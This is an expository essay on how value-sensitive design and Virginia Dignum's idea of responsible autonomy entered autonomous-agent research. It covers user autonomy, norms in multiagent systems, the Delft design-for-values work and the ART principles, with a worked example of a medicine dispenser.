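# How value-sensitive design and responsible autonomy entered agent research

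## Human values in design and norms in agent systems: the background

Value-sensitive design is a method for building technology around the values of the people it affects. Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed it from the early 1990s in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. Research on autonomous agents, which are programs and robots that choose their own actions in pursuit of goals, grew up over the same years in another part of computer science, and the two fields had little contact at first. Agent researchers began to borrow from value-sensitive design in the late 1990s, though most of this work took place at Delft University of Technology in the 2010s. They already had a technical account of rules that programs can obey or break, and value-sensitive design had ways of finding out which human values a technology affects.

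### Value-sensitive design

Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, trace the method to a 1992 paper in which Friedman and Peter Kahn analysed human agency and responsible computer system design. The name first appeared in 1996. In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where they set up a laboratory for the work. In their 2006 chapter, *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, the three define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, which can include morning tea or a wise leader. The method has always leaned towards values with moral weight, though, and Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, added "with a focus on ethics and morality" to the definition.

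In Friedman and Hendry's account, value-sensitive design starts from the premise that all technologies reflect human values to some degree and affect those values in turn. A technology's features make some values easier to realise and others harder, and its users' goals determine the rest. For example, an online calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail supports accountability in an office but makes privacy difficult. Friedman and her colleagues therefore reject both the idea that values are simply inscribed in a device and the idea that society alone decides what the device will mean.

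Van den Hoven (2007), in *ICT and Value Sensitive Design*, retells a case about mapping software that Jenkins and McCauley had reported the year before. To trace the flow of water across a landscape, the algorithm fills in the hollows, because otherwise it cannot calculate which way the water runs. Many of those hollows are isolated wetlands, home to species that live in few other places. The wetlands vanish from the map, so planners who rely on it cannot protect them. Nobody had intended this, although van den Hoven remarks that some local authorities might welcome it.

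Value-sensitive design tries to catch such effects early through three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, designers ask whom the system will affect, which values are at stake, what each value means and how to trade one against another. In the empirical investigation, they study the people around the technology, using anything from interviews and surveys to heart-rate measurements. In the technical investigation, they either examine how an existing mechanism helps or hinders a value, or build a new mechanism to support it.

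An early project on web cookies shows how the three kinds of investigation inform each other. Friedman, Edward Felten and their colleagues first drew five criteria for informed consent from the literature on research ethics: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. In a technical investigation, they then assessed successive versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, from 1995 onwards, against these criteria. The browsers had improved, but in 1999 a newly installed one still accepted every cookie without telling the user. The team redesigned the Mozilla browser so that a sidebar listed each cookie as a site set it, with third-party cookies in red. While evaluating the redesign, they found a problem that the conceptual analysis had missed. People who face constant requests for consent start to accept or decline by rote, so the requests themselves can destroy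 informed consent. The team therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. The method's developers insist on repeating the investigations because evidence about users can change the working definition of a value, as it did here.

The method also requires designers to consider people who do not use the system. Direct stakeholders interact with a system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. Kahn, Friedman and colleagues studied large screens that give an office worker a live view of the plaza outside. The worker was a direct stakeholder, and the people walking through the plaza, filmed without their knowledge, were indirect ones. The researchers surveyed 750 of these passers-by and found that more women than men were concerned about the invasion of privacy. An experiment confined to the office would have measured only the benefits. Because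 almost anyone is an indirect stakeholder in something, Friedman and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, giving priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat.

### Design for values at Delft

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, holds that values are what people have reason to value, whether or not they actually do. Defining value as what people consider important would include some bad things. In *Design for values*, van de Poel (2024) gives the example of people who think it important to treat others differently because of their race, gender or age, but their view does not make discrimination morally valuable.

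Van de Poel uses "design for values" as an umbrella term that includes value-sensitive design, so the boundary between the two is loose. Brey (2009) classes value-sensitive design as an approach within computer science, not ethics, whereas Van den Hoven, also at Delft, came to the subject from applied ethics. By his account, applied ethics took off in the 1960s, when philosophers began to contribute to public arguments about the Vietnam War and civil rights. By 2007 he saw it entering a "design turn", in which ethicists also think about the institutions and incentives that would let their conclusions take effect. John Rawls had already treated justice as a matter of principles for designing a society's basic institutions, and Van den Hoven extended this idea to technology. He argues that talk of privacy or patient-centred care is an empty promise until it shapes the architecture and specifications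 of systems, and that the makers should be able to demonstrate that it has. He calls this "front-loading ethics", meaning that the moral thinking is done while the design is still open.

If values are what people have reason to pursue, a designer cannot simply accept the values that stakeholders express in interviews. Someone has to ask whether people do have reason to pursue them. Van de Poel proposes settling this through collective moral deliberation rather than leaving it to the designers or their clients. Values that no stakeholder mentioned may also come up in that deliberation.

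The other is the insistence on requirements that an engineer can work from. Values are too abstract to guide a design directly, so the designer chooses a conception of the value, translates it into norms, and then translates the norms into design requirements. Van de Poel calls this layered structure a values hierarchy. The choice of conception matters because different conceptions of the same value can lead to different requirements. In a health app, for example, if privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as it can and delete the data after a time. If privacy means control, the app needs an interface through which users decide what to share with whom, and a database that records their decisions. A third conception, Helen Nissenbaum's "contextual integrity", holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting. People expect to share medical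 data with a doctor but not with an employer, for instance. An app built on this conception needs rules about data flows from the outset.

It is harder to establish whether a finished product embodies its intended values, and van de Poel concedes that no good methods exist for checking. The nature of values may be part of the reason. In a chapter of the school's 2015 handbook (abstract published by the Delft Design for Values Institute), Peter Kroes and van de Poel compare measuring a value with measuring a physical quantity. Physical measurement rests on well-tested theories and procedures that a measure of fairness lacks, so choosing a measure of fairness takes a further value judgement. They argue that this choice need not be arbitrary, because technical codes and standards can embody a reasoned consensus about it.

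### Agents, and why they need norms

Agent researchers have never fully agreed on what an agent is. Jennings and Wooldridge define it as a computer system situated in some environment and capable of autonomous action there to meet its design objectives, a definition they expect most of the field to accept. By autonomous they mean that the system can act without the direct intervention of humans or other agents, and that it controls its own actions and internal state. Many researchers also require an agent to be flexible, meaning that it responds to changes in good time, takes the initiative, and interacts with other agents and people. A multiagent system is a set of such agents, sometimes including people, that interact and depend on each other. An agent usually acts for someone, its principal, as a bidding program acts for a buyer.

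The best-known model of an agent's internal design is the belief-desire-intention model, or BDI, which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. Beliefs are the agent's information about its surroundings. Desires are the outcomes it might pursue, and intentions are the outcomes it has committed to, along with plans for reaching them. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe an interpreter that runs such an agent in a loop. The agent generates options in response to events, deliberates among them, adds the chosen ones to its intentions and carries out a step. It then takes in new events and drops whatever it has achieved or can no longer achieve. Commitment saves computation, because a program with limited time cannot reconsider everything at every step. The model was practical enough to be used in OASIS, an air-traffic management system that was on trial at Sydney airport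 when Rao and Georgeff wrote. BDI does not separately represent why a goal is worth pursuing.

An engineer who writes every agent in a system can program them all to cooperate, but this isn't possible in an open system. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) describes the typical conditions: agents come and go at will, they represent different principals whose goals may conflict, and the system has no control over how they make decisions. Some agents may be malicious or incompetent. In an online market, for example, a seller may keep the money and ship nothing. Open systems therefore need norms, which are rules of expected behaviour that an agent can follow or break. Because compliance can't be taken for granted, Fornara and Colombetti (2008) argue in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions* that norms also need enforcement.

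Regimentation means building a rule into a system so that no agent can break it. Noriega and colleagues credit Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot with distinguishing this from stating a norm. In their banking example, a bank can regiment account balances by programming its computers so that an account never goes below zero. But it cannot stop customers from writing cheques for more money than their accounts hold, so it can only regulate this conduct by forbidding it and dealing with the consequences. Noriega and colleagues add that a constraint an agent cannot violate looks less like a norm than like a law of physics.

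Regimentation and enforcement both have drawbacks. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, report the common assumption that regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient. Some norms cannot be regimented. A library, for example, cannot make it impossible to keep a book beyond two weeks. Enforcement does not deter violations if the sanctions are too low, and if they are too high, an agent that has broken one norm has no reason to respect the others. Grossi and colleagues also develop an intermediate method, in which the system lets an agent act, then checks the condition and undoes the action if the check fails. If the rules forbid throwing a six, ordinary regimentation would have to ban throwing the die, whereas the delayed check undoes only the throws that land on six.

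### The gap between the two fields

This work gives a sophisticated account of how to get agents to comply with norms, but a much thinner one of what the norms are for. Grossi and colleagues ask how to make agents follow the norms that the system's designer has specified, and mostly leave aside whether those norms are good. Noriega and colleagues do give purposes for regulation, which are to reduce uncertainty, simplify decisions, allocate risk and limit liability. These are good reasons for having some rules, but they do little to distinguish fair rules from unfair ones. A marketplace that barred sellers of one nationality could be perfectly predictable. An agent that has only the rule also cannot tell when an exception would serve the rule's purpose. For example, a hospital's agent that must never disclose patient records would wrongly withhold an unconscious patient's allergies from an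 ambulance crew.

Value-sensitive design had the opposite problem. The survey by Friedman and colleagues covers 14 methods, including stakeholder analysis, scenarios, sketches, interviews, coding manuals and a deck of discussion cards. These help people think and talk about values, but none supplies a formal language in which a program could represent a value and reason with it. The 2006 chapter does mention one program with a built-in ranking of values, Ludwin Fuchs's notification service for groups who work together online. It gives one person's wish for privacy priority over the others' wish to know what that person is doing. But Fuchs had fixed that ranking in advance, so the software did not weigh the values itself. In the terms of agent research, he had regimented a value preference.

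Agents that weighed values themselves would need a list of values and an account of how they relate. Friedman and colleagues had published a list of 13, from human welfare and privacy to courtesy and calmness, but they meant it as a prompt for designers and said it was incomplete. Many agent researchers took their lists from social psychology. Shalom Schwartz had proposed a theory of basic values in 1992 and tested it with surveys in 20 countries. He treats values as desirable goals that hold across situations and guide people's lives, and he distinguishes ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He argues that people in very different cultures recognise all ten but rank them differently.

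Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as conformity and tradition, tend to go together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as achievement (the pursuit of personal success) often does with benevolence (care for the people close to one). The theory is attractive to programmers because the list is short, it shows which values tend to conflict, and questionnaires exist for measuring how a given person ranks them. But it describes what people do value, including power and hedonism, and even a careful measurement of that ranking does not answer van de Poel's question of whether people have reason to value these things.

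## How value-sensitive design reached agent research

Batya Friedman brought value-sensitive design to agent researchers at the First International Conference on Autonomous Agents in February 1997, in a paper written with Helen Nissenbaum on how software agents affect their users' autonomy. The paper seems to have had little effect on agent research at the time. A more lasting connection formed from about 2010 in Delft, where ethicists of technology and agent researchers worked at the same university. By the early 2020s, tutorials for agent researchers included value-sensitive design.

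### The autonomy of the user

Friedman and Nissenbaum had begun work on the question by the previous year. Their 1996 call for a workshop at the main conference on human-computer interaction, *User Autonomy*, describes a colleague who was delighted to have video-conferencing in his office. After his first session, he realised that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch, so he could not tell whether anyone was still watching or listening. He fixed an index card to the camera that he could flip down over the lens, and sewed a felt bag to muffle the microphone.

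They define autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. Agent researchers already applied the same word to programs. A program with more autonomy in the researchers' sense may reduce its user's autonomy if it acts in ways the user cannot follow or stop, or increase it if it takes over chores that kept the user from a goal.

At the time, researchers judged agents by their competence, completeness, correctness, efficiency, reliability and trust. In *Software Agents and User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1997) proposed user autonomy as "an essential complement" to these criteria. They expected agents to be everywhere in computing soon, and wanted the field to settle on comprehensive measures of excellence while it was still forming. The older criteria mostly concern how well an agent does its job. A mail filter could do very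 well on them and still delete messages by a rule its user would reject on seeing it.

The paper includes a framework for working out how an agent's design promotes or undermines autonomy. *User Autonomy* (Friedman, 1998), the report on the earlier workshop, gives an adapted version for computer systems in general. It has four parts. The first is the system's capability. A system without a microphone switch, for example, denies its users privacy however skilled they are. The second is complexity, because a function that takes a long sequence of key presses may be unusable in practice. The third is the user's knowledge of how the system works. The fourth is misrepresentation, as when the text on a software package gives buyers false expectations.

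Friedman's main example of missing knowledge is an agent that filters mail or news and can be trained. It may produce very good results, but its user doesn't know why it deleted one message or passed over one story. Some agent researchers had started to add explanations, such as pointing to another situation in which the agent had recommended a similar action. Friedman credits them for this but notes that the rules themselves remain hidden, so users still cannot readily check whether the agent's judgements match their own principles. The report suggests, among other things, that agents collect and display a history of their actions.

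Both the paper and the workshop accept that some limits on user autonomy are justifiable. Safety may require a system to restrain users who are malicious, or who mean well but have poor judgement. A person's larger goals can also require limits on their less important wishes. For example, standard interfaces remove some choices, but they may give people more control overall because people don't have to relearn every new machine.

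Mark Rosenstein, a workshop participant, described a harder case. His group had built a system to train US Navy technicians to start up a steam propulsion plant. Several sequences of steps would work, and students who explored them came to understand the plant well, but the Navy wanted students to learn only one. It had good reasons, since crews rotate and a fixed routine is easier to carry out under stress, though the risk of equipment breaking was also a good reason to teach the alternatives. How much freedom a user should have therefore depends on the setting, and the framework has no rule for deciding.

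### Whether to delegate at all

In the same months, two well-known researchers, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, were publicly debating whether people should hand tasks to agents at all. They debated at a conference on intelligent interfaces in January 1997 and again at the human-computer interaction conference in March, with the Marina del Rey conference in between.

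*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from both occasions. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his own term for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse it. He showed a display that plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long officials had taken to decide on treatment. Odd lines of dots appeared, and his team suspected a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found young people from one county who had all been brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. He doubted that anyone could have programmed an agent to anticipate such a pattern, which the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

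Maes replied that this approach suits trained people working with orderly data. By 1997 the typical user was becoming less expert and less patient, and the World Wide Web was too large and changed too often to lay out on a screen. People with too much to do have always delegated, and she saw no other solution. Her group's Kasbah system let a user tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD within two months, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9. She answered the objection that agents leave their users ignorant by saying that she was content never to learn how to repair her car, as long as someone else could.

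Maes and Shneiderman differed most over responsibility. In the written positions for their March debate, *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Maes presented it as a relief that people would no longer take responsibility for every move the computer makes. Shneiderman thought that users who feel in control are willing to answer for what they do, and that lifelike agents weaken this willingness. He later told a story about his autofocus camera, which Maes had offered as an example of an agent Shneiderman was happy to use. A colleague had borrowed it to photograph the debate, and nearly all the pictures came out blurred because the colleague didn't know which part of the frame the camera focused on. Shneiderman divided the blame among himself, the colleague and perhaps the manufacturer.

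On other points they agreed more than the billing suggested. Maes said that users must be able to understand an agent and must never feel out of control. Shneiderman said he could have written her slide on this himself, though he didn't see most agent developers following it. He also conceded "half a point" on adaptive software, provided that the adaptation stays below the surface, as it does in a car engine.

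Friedman and Nissenbaum's framework helps sort out this disagreement because it doesn't equate autonomy with doing everything oneself. The owner of the CD has set the goal and the limits, so he or she loses little autonomy by handing over the haggling. The loss would be greater if the agent had inferred the price limits from the owner's past behaviour without disclosing them. Maes and Shneiderman both wanted users to understand their agents. Friedman and Nissenbaum went further by making the user's autonomy a criterion for evaluating an agent, alongside its competence.

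### What agent researchers took up at the time

In *The First Autonomous Agents Conference*, Johnson and Hayes-Roth (1998) explain that the organisers of the Marina del Rey conference wanted a broad meeting that leaned heavily towards implemented systems, and were wary of theory confined to idealised problems. They accepted 59 of 168 papers. The report doesn't mention Friedman and Nissenbaum's paper, but the omission means little because the report summarises papers by area rather than individually.

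The report is more revealing about what counted as success. One invited speaker presented Guardian, an agent that monitors patients after heart surgery. In a simulated intensive-care unit, it diagnosed and treated the patient correctly in all 100 trials, while eight of the ten doctors and nurses who took the same test made serious errors. This impressive result measures competence, correctness and reliability, which were already on the list that Friedman and Nissenbaum wanted to extend.

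A paper from two years later is better evidence of how far their argument had spread. In *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design*, published in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Heckman and Wobbrock (1999) discuss when the law would hold designers responsible for harm. Much of their advice could have come from the user-autonomy framework. They want people to be able to oversee agents, even if this slows the agents down. They also want users to be able to see what an agent can do and how it will decide, so that they can judge when to use it and when to stop it. If users cannot see this, Heckman and Wobbrock expect the law to hold the designer responsible.

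Heckman and Wobbrock's 17 references include three works by Maes and one by Shneiderman, but nothing by Friedman or Nissenbaum. They had more reason than most to cite Friedman and Nissenbaum's paper, but they reached similar conclusions from the law of negligence and product liability instead. A single reference list cannot show that the whole field ignored the paper.

People who studied values in design were also reading about agents in the 1990s, though there is less sign that agent builders were reading work on values in design. Friedman's 1997 edited volume, *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, has a part on practising value-sensitive design. The contents list from CSLI Publications also includes a chapter by Brenda Laurel on interface agents and one by Friedman and Lynette Millett on how people reason about computers as moral agents.

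### Ethicists and agent researchers in Delft

The next clear link is a paper that three researchers from Delft's Interactive Intelligence group presented in May 2010 at a Toronto workshop on agent-oriented software engineering, the study of methods for developing agent systems. *Principles for value-sensitive agent-oriented software engineering* (Detweiler, Hindriks and Jonker, 2011) sets out six principles that a design method must meet to deal properly with values. The researchers tested Tropos, a method in which developers model a planned system as a set of actors with goals, plans and dependencies on one another, against these principles. Tropos comes close to meeting them because it includes "soft goals", which have no sharp test for whether the system has achieved them. But unlike value-sensitive design, it doesn't treat values explicitly.

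The workshop was part of the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). The Marina del Rey series had merged with two other meetings in 2002 to form AAMAS, so Detweiler and colleagues were addressing much the same community as Friedman and Nissenbaum had. This time, agent researchers made the proposal, and it concerned their own methods. The paper's record lists Christian Detweiler under both Delft's computer science faculty and its Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management, where the university's ethicists of technology work.

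Three years later Friedman herself spoke at AAMAS, in Saint Paul, Minnesota. In the abstract of her invited talk, *Agents of Value*, she argues that agents act on behalf of others, so to act well they must take account of what those people consider important in life. She planned to introduce the audience to stakeholder analysis, value scenarios and her group's discussion cards. Catholijn Jonker, who co-wrote the Toronto paper, was one of the four editors of the proceedings, so the Delft group may have been involved in the invitation. The biography printed with the abstract lists the fields that had used value-sensitive design by then, including human-robot interaction, computer security and civil engineering, but not multiagent systems.

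The ethicists also included agent researchers in their work. In 2015 Jeroen van den Hoven, Pieter Vermaas and Ibo van de Poel published the *Handbook of Ethics, Values, and Technological Design*, which collected the Delft approach. Aldewereld, Dignum and Tan (2015) wrote its chapter on software, *Design for values in software development*. Huib Aldewereld and Virginia Dignum already knew how to write norms for agents, having both worked on norms and organisations in multiagent systems.

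By June 2017 Dignum was executive director of the university's Delft Design for Values Institute, a post that joined the two groups (*Three Principles on Which AI Development Should Be Based*, 2017). That August the institute announced her paper on responsible autonomy as part of its own research, in *Responsible Autonomy in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Meanwhile Jonker and her colleague Birna van Riemsdijk were working on agents that assist people in daily life. One project, on what TU Delft calls "socially adaptive electronic partners", aimed to develop software that adjusts to people's norms and values so that people need not rearrange their lives around it.

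Joint work is stronger evidence of influence than working at the same university. In November 2016 Friedman, van den Hoven, Jonker and others ran a week-long workshop in Leiden, where 41 researchers drew up an agenda for the next decade of value-sensitive design. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. Its authors include the founder of the method, a leading Delft ethicist and a leading Delft agent researcher.

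One of the eight challenges concerns intelligent algorithms, which were not among the 15 challenges that Friedman and David Hendry proposed in 2015. Jason Millar and Dave Miller, who wrote this part, observe that such algorithms will work within multiagent systems of people and other algorithms. The algorithms may act too fast for people to monitor, and machine learning weakens the link between what a designer does and how the product behaves. Millar and Miller suggest analysing the algorithms as stakeholders, and ask how to balance the values of these "technological stakeholders" against those of people. Agent researchers, by contrast, usually treat an agent as representing a principal, whose values are the ones at stake.

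The Delft Design for Values Institute chose design for human autonomy as its theme for 2024–2025, returning to the subject Friedman and Nissenbaum started with. The resulting white paper, *Design for Human Autonomy* (2025), combines work in philosophy, design, robotics and AI.

### Tutorials on ethics in agent systems

At AAMAS 2020, Pradeep Murukannaiah of Delft and Nirav Ajmeri and Munindar Singh of North Carolina State University taught a tutorial on ethics in sociotechnical systems. These systems include people and organisations, the agents that serve them, and the norms between them. The three had previously taught the engineering of decentralised agent systems, and now added moral philosophy, privacy law, and the psychology of values. They also covered ways to elicit people's value preferences, but their outline had no item on value-sensitive design.

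Two years later, the same three people taught *Ethics in Sociotechnical Systems* (2022), a tutorial at AAAI, one of the largest general AI conferences. Its programme gives value-sensitive design 20 minutes under the heading of software engineering. They had already taught versions of the tutorial at two other conferences in 2020 and at AAMAS 2021.

A two-hour version in July 2023 cut the slot to 15 minutes. In the slides, *Ethics in Multiagent Systems*, Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and Singh (2023) match tasks in value-sensitive design to tools that agent researchers had built. Axies, for example, helps people identify the values relevant to a context, Xipho helps developers put values into a model of an agent, and Elessar deals with conflicts between values. Xipho dates from 2014 and was presented as a way to build context-aware agents. To some extent, then, value-sensitive design gave agent researchers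 a way to organise work they had already done.

The slides' bibliography supports a direct but thin link to Friedman's group. It lists the 2017 survey of methods by Friedman, Hendry and Alan Borning, but not the 1997 paper on user autonomy or anything by Dignum, van den Hoven or van de Poel. It even omits the Toronto paper, although Ajmeri and colleagues also set out to combine value-sensitive design with agent-oriented software engineering, used Tropos for their main example, and included a member of the same Delft group. The slides do have a personal connection to Delft through Jonker, who co-authored three of the works in the bibliography and is thanked by name on the last slide.

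## Responsible autonomy and the three principles

An autonomous system can face new moral questions after its design is finished, however careful its designers were. Virginia Dignum addressed this problem in *Responsible Autonomy*, a short paper for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in August 2017. Dignum (2017) argues that values must enter such a system through both the design process and the algorithms it uses to deliberate. The aim of responsible autonomy is for systems that act without direct human control to act in line with human values, with clear responsibility for the results.

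### What the approach adds to engineering

Dignum assumes that developers follow the usual cycle of analysis, design, implementation and evaluation, and adds three activities to the analysis phase. Developers identify the values of the society in which the system will operate. They decide whether the user, the surrounding infrastructure or the system itself will deliberate when a moral choice comes up. They also choose a method for linking values to formal requirements, such as van de Poel's values hierarchy.

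The three investigations of value-sensitive design have no step for choosing who deliberates. The redesigned Mozilla browser informed users about cookies in the same way every time, but an agent may meet a conflict between values that nobody foresaw. Developers have to plan early who will deliberate, because the choice determines what they must build. A car that a person supervises needs displays and alarms, for example, whereas one controlled by road infrastructure needs equipment in the road.

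### Accountability, responsibility and transparency

Dignum wants AI systems to rest on accountability, responsibility and transparency (ART). Accountability means that people can derive a system's decision from the algorithms and data it used. This requires the system to represent the moral values and social norms that apply where it operates. Responsibility means that a clear chain links the decision to the user, owner, manufacturer, developer and anyone else whose actions contributed to it, even when the system was the direct cause. Transparency means that people can inspect the algorithms and the data, including where the data came from and how they change.

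Dignum presents these principles as an extension of autonomy, interactivity and adaptability, the three properties Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders used in 2004 to define when a program counts as an agent. Roughly, an agent responds to its surroundings (interactivity), can change its own state without an outside prompt (autonomy), and can change the rules by which it does so (adaptability). These properties describe what a system can do, while ART concerns what people may demand of it and its makers. Dignum doesn't match the two lists item by item in the IJCAI paper, but her later definitions suggest how they fit together. People who interact with a system can ask for an explanation. If the system acts by itself, someone has to establish who is responsible. If it also learns, its behaviour no longer follows from its original code alone, so inspection matters more.

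Later in the same paper, Dignum redefines accountability to cover answerability, blameworthiness and liability, and responsibility to mean being in charge, or being the cause of a success or failure. This changes the meaning of responsibility, because responsibility defined as causation can stop at the machine instead of following a chain back to people.

### Four ways to place a moral decision

Dignum points out that the machine's own part in a decision is often small, whereas most research on ethical machines assumes that the machine decides. She distinguishes four options and matches three of them to a ranking of systems from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's 2008 book *Moral Machines*. In that ranking, tools, such as search engines, only carry their engineers' values. Assistants follow hard-wired ethical rules. Artificial moral agents can reflect on their moral behaviour, argue about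 it and adjust it.

Human control, the option Dignum assigns to tools, makes a person or group responsible for the decision. It ranges from an autopilot that a person supervises to a "guardian angel" that supervises the person. The system has to reason in real time, keep the user aware of the situation, explain itself and present its internal state in an understandable form. In her table of the options, Dignum delegates all three principles to the user. This is plausible for accountability and responsibility but less so for transparency, because users can see only what the designers choose to display. Human control also matches tools only loosely, because she defines tools as having no autonomy, while an autopilot has a good deal.

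Dignum's "regulation" option builds the decision into the environment, so that the system never faces a dilemma. Her example is a smart highway whose infrastructure controls the vehicles on it. Agent researchers call this regimentation, and her term can mislead because they often use "regulation" for rules that people remain free to break. Developers need a formal link from values to norms to behaviour, but they can do the moral reasoning before the system runs, so an assistant with limited moral reasoning is enough. Institutions are accountable and responsible, and the system must be transparent. Dignum also asks for institutions that monitor and control behaviour. Monitoring would be of little use if deviation were impossible, so she may be allowing for infrastructure that fails, or for some ordinary enforcement.

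An artificial moral agent takes the moral and social consequences of its actions into account when it decides what to do. It must also explain its behaviour in moral terms. Like regulation, this option needs a formal link from values to behaviour, but it also needs rules for moral reasoning and enough speed to apply them in real time. Dignum suggests that the agent could learn from examples to classify actions as right or wrong. Her table places all three principles in the system itself.

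The difficulty of the computation depends on the ethical theory the agent follows. A consequentialist agent judges actions by their results, so it has to predict those results. Dignum suggests using dynamic logics for this, which describe how actions change the world. A deontological agent judges actions by rules and duties, so it has to reason about its possible actions and what the norms permit. For this she suggests deontic logics. An agent that followed virtue ethics would have to reason about its own motives, and Dignum thinks it would also need some way of dealing with regret.

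Under all three theories, a designer must decide how far the agent traces an action's consequences, because they have no natural limit in space or time. This applies even to an agent that follows duties, since it can usually check whether two duties are consistent only by working out their effects. The agent's decisions also depend on how it ranks values. Dignum expects that, in an unavoidable crash, a car that ranks hedonism highest will protect its passenger, and one that ranks benevolence highest will protect pedestrians.

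The remaining option is to choose at random. The argument is that if it is wrong to choose between two wrongs, a machine should not choose deliberately. Dignum describes this as an approximation of human behaviour, and cites evidence that people under time pressure tend to favour justice and fairness over careful reasoning. But that evidence doesn't support a random choice, because consistently favouring fairness is not random. In her view, neither accountability nor responsibility is possible under this option. She seems less committed to it than to the others. It has no row in her table, and she leaves it out when she lists the choices for the analysis phase. Her 2018 slides, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, give "Trust!" as its only requirement.

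### One dose for two patients

Dignum mentions a medicine dispenser that has too little of a drug for two patients, but does not work through the example. Suppose a hospital ward has one dose left at night and both patients need it.

Under human control, the dispenser calls a nurse, displays each patient's condition and the time left, and waits. The nurse makes the decision and is responsible for it. This works if the nurse arrives with enough time to read the display. If the alarm sounds with only a minute left and the screen highlights one name, the nurse takes responsibility for what is in effect the machine's choice.

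With regulation, the hospital could keep a reserve and have the dispenser reorder long before the stock runs out. A committee could also write a priority rule and lock the dispenser so that it releases the last dose only to the patient the rule selects. The committee can spend weeks reasoning about the rule, and the hospital is accountable for it. But the reserve can run out after a missed delivery, and the rule may rank both patients equally.

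An artificial moral agent would weigh the patients' claims itself. A consequentialist dispenser would estimate which patient would benefit more from the drug. A deontological one might fill the prescription that a doctor entered first, because the hospital had already made a commitment. Either would have to record its reasons in terms the patients' families could understand.

A random draw treats the two patients equally and needs no medical data. It is easy to defend if their needs are the same, but very hard if one patient would die without the drug and the other would have an uncomfortable night.

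Dignum presents the options as alternatives, but regulation mainly affects how often the dilemma arises, while the others determine what happens once it does. A sensible hospital would combine them. It might keep a reserve, call the nurse if the reserve runs out, and draw lots only if the nurse finds no reason to favour one patient. Responsibility would then depend on which stage failed, with the hospital answering for an empty reserve and the nurse for a careless judgement.

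### Responsible but not accountable

Dignum's text and table are inconsistent about whether an artificial moral agent can be accountable. In the text, she suggests that the algorithmic option is "not accountable but responsible". A machine-learning system may be unable to explain its decision, but one can point to it as the cause and so call it directly responsible. She contrasts this with chief executives who have said they were answerable for business decisions but not responsible for possible fraud, citing an interview with Kenneth Lay of Enron. In the table, however, the system is accountable by explanation and responsible by deliberation.

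Dignum may have had different machines in mind. The passage concerns a learned model that cannot explain its decisions, while the table sets out requirements for an agent that can. On that reading, the dispenser would be accountable if it could show why it ranked one patient above the other. But Dignum's definition of accountability includes blameworthiness and liability, and explaining a decision doesn't make the dispenser blameworthy or liable. If a patient died because the dispenser had misread a chart, a full record of its reasoning would help the family find out what went wrong, but the dispenser still couldn't compensate them.

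Causation is also too weak a basis for responsibility. Lightning causes fires, but nobody holds it responsible for them. The causal definition also conflicts with Dignum's view of random choice. A machine that draws lots causes the outcome as much as one that calculates, yet she says that responsibility is impossible when the choice is random. The difference must be deliberation, as the table implies. But people built, bought and installed even the machine that deliberates, and Dignum's first definition extends to all of them. The same is true of a machine that chooses at random, because someone decided to install the random mechanism, and a hospital that draws lots for the last dose can explain and defend its decision to do so.

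### How responsibility moved towards people

Dignum soon changed her definitions, in a September 2017 article for the journal of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2017) defined responsibility as "the role of people themselves", together with the capability of AI systems to answer for decisions and identify errors. It defined accountability as the need to explain and justify decisions to partners, users and others with whom the system interacts. Dignum also asked who would be to blame if a driverless car harmed a pedestrian. Her candidates included the builders of the sensors and software, the authorities that allowed the car on the road, the owner who adjusted its settings and the car itself.

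Dignum's March 2018 article for Delft Design for Values, *The ART of AI Design*, kept these definitions and still had the car on the list. *Bringing A.R.T. to A.I*, which appeared on ITU's website before the agency's May 2018 summit on AI, says more firmly that the car "is not accountable, it is an artefact", although it represents all of these stakeholders. Dignum assigns responsibility to people as they develop, manufacture, sell and use AI systems, but the definition still includes the capability of systems to answer for their decisions.

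By 2019 Dignum had moved to Umeå University in Sweden. In her book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2019) writes that "responsibility can never lie with the AI system", because an artefact cannot be a responsible actor. She had also changed her view of legal personhood for autonomous systems, or at least her emphasis. In the IJCAI paper she reported working on formal definitions of the three principles to explore such personhood, but in the book she attributes proposals for it more to science fiction than to science. She argues that AI systems operate on behalf of companies and people, whose existing legal standing is sufficient to deal with the issues.

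This makes it clear that people are responsible, but not which people. When a mortgage is refused, those who Dignum says could be responsible include the developer, the suppliers of the data, the legislator who authorised the use of such systems and the user who accepted the result. She concedes that distributing responsibility among them is not simple. Yorke-Smith (2020), who reviewed the book for the journal *Prometheus*, asked who would disagree with its central point, that people should design and use AI responsibly. He found that it lacked practical details of how to do so, and he would have liked case studies.

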